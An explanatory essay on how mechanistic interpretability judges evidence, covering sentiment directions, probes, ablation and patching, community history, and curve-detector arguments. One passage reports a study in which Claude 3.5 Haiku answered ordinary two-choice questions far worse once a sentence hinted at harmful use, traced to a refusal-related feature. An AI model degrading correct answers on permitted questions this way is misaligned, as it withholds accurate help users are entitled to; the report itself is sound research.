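# How Mechanistic Interpretability Decides What Counts as a Real Finding

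## What does mechanistic interpretability claim to find?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the parts and computations inside it. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but they don't design the resulting computations, so people have to work those out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with that knowledge.

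Some researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Others start from a concept people already have and look for the part of the network that represents it. Testing is the difficult step in both approaches, because a hypothesis can pass one reasonable test and fail another.

### One prompt through a language model

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a favourite test subject because it is tiny by present standards. Given the text "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", it tends to continue with a word like "great". When "horrible" and "hated" replace "incredible" and "enjoyed", it tends to continue with "terrible".

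The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. The stream then passes through 12 layers, each of which adds to it.

A layer begins with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. A head working at the final "is" computes how much to draw from each token so far, mixes information from those positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at "is". A block of neurons (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) comes next and works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the products, and passes the sum through a function that flattens most negative values to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron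 multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by its activation and adds the product to the stream. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay as training set them.

Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write each layer as a sum:

new stream = old stream + output of the heads + output of the neurons

This additive structure lets researchers isolate a single part's contribution and remove it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "is" into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The score for "great" minus the score for "terrible" is the logit difference, a common measure of how strongly the model favors one token over the other.

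### The working vocabulary

A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, usually as a neuron or as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across many activations, and a feature is strong when the activations contain a lot of its pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" can mean either the vehicle, which is the neuron or direction, or the content, which is the property it represents. Researchers can identify the vehicle correctly and still misinterpret its content.

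A polysemantic neuron responds to several properties that seem unrelated, so no single label fits it. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one number stores two features, the first by adding 1 and the second by subtracting 1. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear in one in ten thousand. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues also show that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both features, although the directions still do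 not overlap. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry will match one feature, but results have been mixed.

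A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The parts can be attention heads and neuron blocks, or they can be features.

The remaining terms name tests. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a review is positive, and then check on examples not used in training. In ablation, researchers remove a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to a value from another input, and measure what changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, researchers can save an activation from the "incredible" prompt, insert it while the model processes the "horrible" prompt, and check whether "great" becomes more likely relative to "terrible". Ablation and patching both have variants, which do not always give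 the same result.

### A ladder of claims

Researchers use even basic terms, such as "feature", to make claims of different strengths. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activation predicts a concept and also affects behaviour connected with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any subspace of the activations, meaning one direction or several, and treats what that subspace represents as an empirical question. "The model has a sentiment feature" is therefore a much stronger claim under the first definition.

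| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property can be read from the activations | A probe that works on unseen text and beats random directions |
| The network uses it | An intervention that changes the output more than a comparable random one |
| A named part plays a named role | Interventions on which rival accounts of the part predict different results |
| The parts together implement a named algorithm | Tests of how the parts depend on one another, and a measure of what the account leaves out |
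| The account holds on new inputs and in other models | The same tests on data and networks that played no part in finding it |

Published scales divide claims into different levels. Joshi and colleagues use the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened on this very input had one thing been different). In their example, if changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, a researcher may say that the intervention has that effect under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. Shi and colleagues use six levels and warn that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claims below it.

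The distinctions that matter most in the middle of the ladder are between information that a network represents and information that it uses, and between a part's causal relevance and its causal role. Both appear in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the field with neuroscience.

### Sentiment, step by step

The movie-review prompt comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a single direction that tracks whether text is positive or negative. Their simplest method subtracts the average activation over negative adjectives from the average over positive ones. Four other methods, including a probe, gave similar directions in GPT-2 small. They then scored ordinary web text along each direction and had GPT-4 label the tokens at the two extremes.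 GPT-4's labels matched the direction 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. The directions were derived only from movie adjectives, and for one method 30 positive and 30 negative words were enough.

Sentiment is therefore readable, but we need a further check to tell whether the direction tracks sentiment itself, because good news and bad news also differ in subject. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a flip test, which pairs a good-news prompt with a negative prompt that shares the same baseline and checks whether the model's score moves in opposite directions. Without such contrasts, sentiment and topic may vary together throughout the data, in which case no method can distinguish them. A failed probe is also weaker evidence of a missing feature than it looks. In the code that packs two features into one number, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's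 variance, although nearly all the information is there.

The second step is to show that the model uses the information. Hu and colleagues cite human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Showing use requires changing the information and watching the output. Tigges and colleagues did this with movie reviews that Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, had classified correctly. When they ablated the sentiment direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

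In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied eight emotion directions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes that used only those directions classified the sentiment of tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy, against 53% and 54% for random directions. Removing the whole emotion subspace lowered the models' accuracy by more than 9 points, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than 1. But this comparison was uneven, because the emotion subspace held at least six times as much of the activation. When the researchers scaled the emotion removal down to match, it lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than random removal did. On movie-review sentences, the difference was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

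The matched figure probably understates how much the model uses the emotion information, since scaling the removal down leaves much of that information in place. The unmatched figure overstates it. Both are far below what a reader might expect from 90% probe accuracy.

The third step makes a claim about a part of the network and its job, rather than about a direction. Ablating a part can show that it is causally relevant without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover from the deficit caused by permanently destroying it. The sudden loss disturbs regions downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the silenced region does. Ablations in neural networks are also hard to interpret because later parts sometimes compensate for an ablated head. Hu and colleagues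 propose stating the operation a part supposedly performs, then deriving what should change, where, and what should stay the same.

Tigges and colleagues suspected that models store sentiment at neutral tokens, such as commas, and use it later. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about characters who love or hate parties and patched different parts of phrases like "John hates parties,". They froze the attention weights, which kept the model from shifting attention to other tokens. Patching the words while holding the commas fixed cut the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas cut it by 37%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the second result is hard to explain unless the model has stored something there.

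For GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues took the fourth step and proposed an algorithm carried out by nine attention heads. The heads pick out the sentiment words, write a summary at the second "movie", and then read from both the words and the summary to produce the answer at "is". An algorithm adds a claim about the order of the steps and how they depend on each other. The evidence here is that the heads that read from "movie" at the end depend on the information there. Patching the whole circuit at the two sentiment words flipped the model's answer in 97% of cases, but patching it along the sentiment direction alone flipped the answer in 58%. The direction therefore accounts for much of the circuit's effect, but a good deal of the effect depends on other information. They studied attention heads almost exclusively, left most of the neurons unexamined, and described these circuit analyses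 as giving "qualitative hints" of the summary behaviour.

The last step is to test whether the result generalizes. In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the best direction flipped every answer on template prompts with adjectives held back from training, but only 53.5% on real movie-review phrases. For the direction from an ordinary probe, the share fell from 86% to 17%.

Results from other models are also mixed. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, compared the activations of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on positive and negative descriptions of 221 events, written in different tones and for different audiences. Within each model, the direction computed from one set of events lined up almost perfectly with the average positive–negative difference on new events (a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction).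 For individual pairs of texts, though, removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference. Some of the remainder presumably reflects different wording, but some of it varied systematically with tone and audience, so a single direction doesn't fully capture how these models represent sentiment.

Du and colleagues' finding is about directions, and it doesn't show whether those models contain anything like the nine-head algorithm. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models share algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge. They find better support for the weak form. Anyone who claims that a finding "holds in other models" needs to specify which form they mean.

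### What "real" can mean

A real finding here must at least be distinguishable from noise. Researchers usually check this by comparing a direction with random ones. The sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b passes this check easily, but the emotion directions do not when tested on movie-review sentences.

A finding should also not be a product of the method, which is harder to establish. The best-performing direction in Tigges and colleagues' patching tests came from a procedure that searches for the direction that changes the output most when patched. Its success is therefore partly a result of the search, and they themselves warn of overfitting. The agreement between five methods is less reassuring than it first appears, because all five derived their directions from the same set of adjectives. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of measurement as part of the evidence for any interpretation.

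A real finding also holds beyond the inputs tested. The sentiment direction still meets this standard after the fall from 100% to 53.5%, but its effect is smaller than it appeared on the template prompts.

None of these conditions requires that a finding be the only correct description of the network. According to Joshi and colleagues, evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, but does not establish what entities exist. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns", which can be real without being among a system's basic parts. The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules are defined only in terms of cells, but an observer can predict the grid well by tracking the shapes that move across it. A sentiment direction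 could be real in the same way. The same paper expresses doubt that interpretability will give clean answers about which algorithms are "the real ones".

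## Where did the field's standards of evidence come from?

The tests that Tigges and colleagues ran on their sentiment direction come from several disciplines. Scoring a probe on unseen text is ordinary machine-learning practice. Ablation resembles the lesion experiments of neuroscience, such as destroying a song region in a zebra finch's brain. The preference for interventions over correlations has a long history in philosophy. Researchers brought these habits into interpretability and haven't agreed on which should settle a dispute. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described the field's standards as evolving, and wrote that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing.

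Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before the field had a name. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what AlexNet, an image classifier, had learned, and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others went through the neurons of text models by hand and reported some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In most of this work, the evidence was a researcher's description of what a neuron seemed to respond to.

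### Scores and user studies

Machine-learning researchers settle most arguments with a benchmark, a fixed task with a score that anyone can try to beat. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, run user studies in which they give people an explanation and measure its effect on them. According to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), earlier work on explaining AI to its users also divides evaluation into computational metrics and studies with people.

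Neither human judgments nor benchmarks directly measure whether an explanation is true of the network. People can find an explanation clear and helpful even if the network does something else. A benchmark needs an answer key, and nobody has one for the mechanisms inside a large language model, so designers have to pick a substitute, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's output.

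*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that the field has only recently begun to standardise evaluation, and cites the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard and held-out test sets. Before a leaderboard can make results comparable, people have to agree on what goes into it. In *Pixels and Weights*, an ethnography of computer-vision laboratories, Engdahl found that the standards of one benchmark dataset depended on a good deal of less visible work to keep the collaborators aligned.

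### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a third model in *Zoom In* (2020). They compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, where researchers do not agree on what to study or how to judge the results. They described benchmarks and user studies as standards borrowed from neighbouring fields, and suggested borrowing from natural science instead. On this view, researchers should treat a network somewhat like an organism in biology and make falsifiable claims about it.

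Olah and colleagues thought falsifiable claims were hard to make about a whole network, so they studied small circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. But a claim about one circuit covers very little of the model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about the whole model down into claims about circuits.

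The general framework was harder to falsify than the individual circuits. Its three claims were that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues called all three speculative and described their evidence for the third as anecdotal. They also meant the claims partly as advice on a useful way to understand networks, and an experiment cannot refute advice the way a failed prediction can refute a claim about a circuit.

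"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" uses the history of the microscope to defend this kind of research against the criticism that it is too qualitative. According to the essay, the microscope languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative and still changed biology. But the essay also gives a less encouraging example from 1839, when Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Explaining how cells form turned out to be much riskier than observing that they exist, and his third claim, that they form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

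Olah and colleagues drew on neuroscience more than on any other natural science. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, several of them based on classic methods from the study of vision. They judged that together these arguments met the standards of evidence in neuroscience, as they understood them. They also thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them on tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response varies with one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line.

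In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that the field took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Researchers who collect the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron are doing what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. Ablating part of a model is the counterpart of burning or cooling brain tissue. Ideas about what counts as a publishable result carried over too. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

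Sharkey also explains why demonstrating structure once counted for so much. Until about 2021, part of the deep-learning community doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so finding any was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, which researchers answered from 2022 with the superposition hypothesis and sparse autoencoders. By 2025 Sharkey saw another crisis, because the field still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and the new methods had given mixed results on practical tasks. Throughout, researchers kept publishing demonstrations of interpretable structure. These demonstrations are a good answer to the sceptics of 2012, but they do little to show that a particular description of the structure is right.

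In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a reader with a neuroscience background disputed part of Sharkey's history. The reader argued that turning something up or down is the most basic manipulation in any science, so the use of ablation doesn't show that the field borrowed from neuroscience in particular, but thought the comparison of single-neuron findings was fair. Sharkey allows that the field may well be pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning.

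Interpretability inherited standards of evidence from neuroscience, but their value is in question. Sharkey concedes that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress. In his 2024 post *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, Daniel Tan argues that lesion experiments completely fail to reveal the structure of a microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. If he is right, a method can fail even when researchers have perfect access to every part, so the difficulty of recording from living brains can't fully explain neuroscience's slow progress.

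### The case for looking before measuring

In 2024, Olah and Jermyn of Anthropic defended the qualitative side of the tradition at more length in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They observe that most scientists train in mature fields, where people already know what to measure and what the numbers mean. Interpretability has no such agreement, and even the idea of a "feature" is open to debate, so instincts from a mature field may mislead.

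Olah and Jermyn mainly criticize the use of summary statistics, single numbers that stand for a large body of data. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different on a graph. Researchers in an established field know from experience what such a number leaves out. In interpretability, they write, people often define a metric, say that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it with great care. They call this a kind of cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that has the outward form of science without its substance. Error bars show only how precisely someone measured the metric, so they can't confirm that it tracks the property.

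They give an example from their own work. While training sparse autoencoders, their team tried a new penalty based on the tanh function, and the summary statistics looked very promising. The statistics were misleading, which the team discovered only when they inspected the features directly.

A second argument is that researchers can use one number to decide between two well-defined theories, such as general relativity and a specific rival, but not to work out which theories to consider in the first place. A nineteenth-century physicist explaining the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics entirely, however good the measurements. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at that stage, and that researchers need rich observations to find out what the candidate theories are.

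They add two reasons why people use summary statistics anyway. First, line plots and similar formats need single numbers, while someone has to build custom interactive displays for richer data. Second, a familiar format is easy to defend to other scientists, whether or not it suits the problem.

Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers can tell a qualitative result is real by its "signal of structure", meaning structure in the observations that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". It must therefore reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody yet understands what. They present this as an informal counterpart to statistical significance. A significance test compares a specific hypothesis with a null hypothesis, whereas here a researcher notices a pattern nobody predicted and concludes that it is far too complex to be noise or an artifact. Their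 examples are Hooke's cells, the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, and the DeepDream images, which Google researchers made by altering pictures to excite a network's neurons. They hold that such patterns are convincing even if cherry-picked.

The argument works by elimination, so someone has to list the other possible sources of the structure. This is in tension with the essay's point about hypotheses, because if researchers in a young field can't list the possible explanations, they may also overlook a possible artifact. A partial reply is that the researchers wrote the measurement code and know every step of it, which Hooke's contemporaries could hardly say of their lenses. But someone can know every step of a procedure without knowing what patterns it tends to produce.

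The argument is strongest for the curve detectors. A researcher reads their weights directly from the network, without an input image, and nothing in the network's layout favours a curve over any other arrangement of weights, so training must have put the curve there. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that the case is much weaker for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. Some of these maps look highly structured, but mostly because the original photograph was. An outline of a dog may come from the photograph and reveal nothing about the network.

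Sparse autoencoder dictionaries often contain entries that respond to recognisable topics. This pattern may come partly from the text that produced the activations, which is also full of topics, and from the training penalty, which favours entries that are rarely active. Before crediting the network, researchers need to check how much of the pattern would appear anyway, for example by running the same procedure on a network with random weights.

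A single cherry-picked example can prove that something exists, which is all Hooke's drawing had to do, but it can't show what is typical. Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that neurons, or other directions in activation space, are typically understandable. They cited thousands of hours of study, which is much better evidence than one picture, but readers would also need to know how they chose the neurons they studied.

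Unlike a significance test whose assumptions hold, the signal of structure has no error rate, so two researchers who disagree about whether a pattern is "too complex" to be an artifact have no procedure for settling it. Olah and Jermyn accept that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Their warning about metrics still applies, and the saliency-map problem remains, so a careful researcher has reason both to inspect the examples behind a number and to run a control on the examples.

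### What philosophers contributed

Philosophers of science had already spent decades on what makes an explanation causal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* draws on an account in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to intervention, arguing that someone who knows the causes of an outcome can say how it would change if one of them changed. Ablation and patching experiments put this idea into practice.

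Researchers adopted the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing any machine that processes information. The computational level describes what problem the machine solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes how it physically carries out that procedure. For the movie-review prompt, these would be judging the review, collecting and summarising the sentiment words, and multiplying matrices on a chip. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers know nearly everything about the implementation and want explanations at the other two levels. They call interpretability a "strange science" because researchers use empirical methods to study an object whose full formal description they already have.

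Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by four conditions. An explanation must concern the network itself, not the software around it. It must also refer to real entities inside the network, trace an unbroken causal chain from start to finish, and be falsifiable, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) explains as yielding testable predictions. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Two programs can sort a list identically by different methods, so matching outputs alone can't show which method a network uses.

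The condition that an explanation have no gaps is very demanding. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that a definition requiring a complete path from input to output would exclude most early work in the field. Their example is induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "ABABA". The standard account describes what these heads do, but a complete path would also require explaining how the model recognises the repetition and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

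Philosophers disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network's learned representations and the computations over them form an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the search for a "One True Decomposition" and judges a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also denies that there is a single correct explanation.

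The dispute affects how researchers interpret their results. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several, someone looking for the true features has to work out which dictionary is right, while a pluralist can accept both as descriptions at different levels of detail. Pluralism fits better with other sciences, since biologists study cells and whole organisms without asking which are real. It also makes a failed test easy to excuse, because researchers can always say that the explanation serves some other purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its own framework does not stop anyone from choosing a purpose that suits the explanation they favour.

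Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the pluralists more about standards of evidence than about truth. They hold that the evidence a researcher should demand depends on how the explanation will be used, so giving a guarantee about a critical system requires a more precise explanation than crudely trying to steer a model.

Philosophers have changed the field's experiments as well as its vocabulary. Some early studies of "introspection" in language models measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model may know a lot about systems like itself without observing its own states, so accuracy alone does not show introspection. Long and a group of interpretability researchers then built a test that uses a second model, trained on the first model's outputs, as a control. The first model counts as having privileged access only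 if it predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does.

### Two communities and one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four meanings of "mechanistic." In the narrow technical sense, it describes work that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and this is the only meaning that implies anything about evidence. Many people use the word more loosely for any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to a particular community and whatever that community produces, or to all interpretability research.

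Researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of the insides of language models by 2016. They started a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had an interpretability track from 2020. They also learned that their methods could produce misleading evidence. In poorly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and critics showed that attention patterns were a doubtful guide to what a model relied on.

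Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in computer vision to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were attracting growing scepticism. The first articles appeared in the online journal Distill from March 2020, as a thread of invited pieces and commentary. The work moved to Anthropic's own Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, according to Wiegreffe's (2024) timeline. By then the group had turned to language models, which the older community was already studying with similar goals and methods.

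The newcomers often came through AI safety rather than natural language processing. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many natural language processing researchers didn't know this second community existed.

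When the two communities met at academic conferences, the older one complained that the newer one was rediscovering its work. Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A widely read guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the older community's side, and much of their evidence for the quarrel comes from social-media posts, but readers can check the publication dates.

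When researchers overlook earlier work, the loss of controls matters more than misplaced credit. Someone who reinvents the probe without reading the earlier literature may also have to rediscover that it needs a baseline. In 2025, a commenter on Sharkey's post made a harsher version of this criticism, saying that mechanistic methods keep failing at the same points as the methods Olah had wanted to distance them from.

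The communities have since drawn closer, partly for practical reasons. Charities concerned with AI risk have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and students ask for it specifically. Many older researchers now use the label too.

### Publishing outside peer review

Much of the field's work still appears first on company sites and forums. Anthropic opens both *Circuits Updates* (2025) and *Circuits Updates* (2026) by asking readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. Some of the notes describe early work, and others make minor points that the team is unlikely to write up as a paper.

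This format lets researchers report small and unfinished results that they would probably never submit to a journal. In a note from November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They tested three explanations and concluded that a feature associated with refusal was keeping certain attention heads from attending to the right answer. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy to 93%.

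The researchers also reported results that didn't fit. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the right answer should have had a similar effect but didn't consistently, and part of the interaction lay in activations their dictionary didn't capture. This is more candid than many finished papers, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. A June 2026 note by Anthropic fellows is easier to check because it uses an open Qwen model and a public dataset. The fellows trained a sparse autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation and reported that it did worse than the usual kind at identifying a specific turn (74% against 95%).

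Forums add quick public criticism. Sharkey ended his post by proposing that researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. Adam Shai replied by copying a passage of the argument and swapping in "activation", to show that it read almost as well as an argument for the method Sharkey wanted to replace, and Sharkey answered him in the comments. Journal readers rarely see such exchanges. However, forum authors don't have to answer comments, and no editor holds back a post until someone runs a missing control.

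A request to treat results as if they were shared in a lab meeting also works only if readers follow it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Anthropic's work often sets the field's agenda; for example, its 2023 results with sparse autoencoders prompted a rush of follow-up studies. Barez and colleagues now colour-code the citations in their survey's overview to distinguish formally published work from other work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for continuous collaborative reviewing.

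Joshi and colleagues estimated how often the field's claims exceed what its methods can support. They had language models place up to 186 claims from the literature on the causal hierarchy described earlier, and compare each claim's level with the level its method could support. Depending on the model, between 34% and 50% of the claims were rated too strong for their methods. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain.

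## When do pictures and examples count as evidence?

To learn what a neuron does, a researcher usually starts by searching a dataset for the inputs that activate it most, or by constructing an input that activates it as strongly as possible. The results are often striking, and Olah and Jermyn's "signal of structure" relies on observations like these. But even a clear picture can mislead researchers about what the neuron does.

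### How researchers make the pictures

Constructing an input to excite part of a network goes by the name of feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how it works for image classifiers. The researcher starts with random noise, runs it through the network, and computes how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the chosen neuron. Changing every pixel slightly in the helpful direction raises the neuron's activation, and the researcher repeats this many times. If a(x) is the activation on image x, the procedure searches for

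x* = arg max a(x)

which is the image with the highest activation.

Without further restrictions, this search produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. To avoid this, researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. They can also search among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic images. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the generator. Any readable feature visualization therefore depends partly on the constraints researchers chose.

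Collecting dataset examples is simpler than optimising an image. The researcher runs a large set of images or sentences through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks at the inputs with the highest activations. These inputs are real, but they contain many things at once. If a neuron's top photographs all show clocks, the neuron may detect clocks or only their curved rims. An optimised image helps to tell these apart, because the optimisation added everything in it to raise the activation.

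A single optimised image can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron whose picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes and showed mostly fur. The dataset examples supported the broader reading that the neuron responds to fur, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

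### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, dataset examples and five other kinds of evidence to argue that some neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Each of these neurons is supposed to respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation.

| Argument | What the researchers did | Rival explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
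| Feature visualization | Optimised images to excite the neurons, and got curves | The neurons respond to something that only accompanies curves in photographs |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that excite the neurons strongly and moderately | The optimised images are oddities with no bearing on ordinary photographs |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, straight lines and corners on various backgrounds | The neurons respond to any line, or to a particular object or texture |
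| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and the next one started | Each neuron detects something different that happens to look curved |
| Feature implementation | Read the weights that feed into the neurons | The response to curves is a side effect of some other computation |
| Feature use | Followed the weights to later neurons, such as circle detectors | The network has the information but doesn't use it |
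| Handwritten circuits | Set all the weights of a small network by hand to detect curves | The algorithm that people read from the weights wouldn't work |

Synthetic drawings, dataset examples, weights and handmade neurons are each insufficient evidence alone. Synthetic drawings test only the shapes somebody thought to draw, so it helps to check a large dataset that includes others. The weights govern the response to every possible input, but people may misread them, so it also helps to build the algorithm by hand and see whether it works. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that handmade neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but this doesn't establish that InceptionV1 does exactly the same thing.

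The seven arguments aren't fully independent either. To read a curve-detection algorithm from the weights, researchers must already know what the neurons in the previous layer detect, and they learned much of that from feature visualizations and dataset examples. A systematic error in those methods could therefore affect several rows of the table.

Olah and colleagues conceded that the neurons might respond to some rare second kind of stimulus, and that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one neuron in much more detail. It fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and almost all the strongest activations came from images labelled as curves. But strong activations are so rare that the neuron appeared to fire weakly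 or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. The team didn't plot precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true cases detected), because labelling errors would have dominated the recall figure.

The team instead weighted each activation level by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and reports that visualising what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many supposedly unrelated images. This is plausible but somewhat circular. The visualisation shows what would excite the earlier neurons that contributed, and many of those are themselves supposed curve detectors, so it may show a curve even if a person would see none in the photograph.

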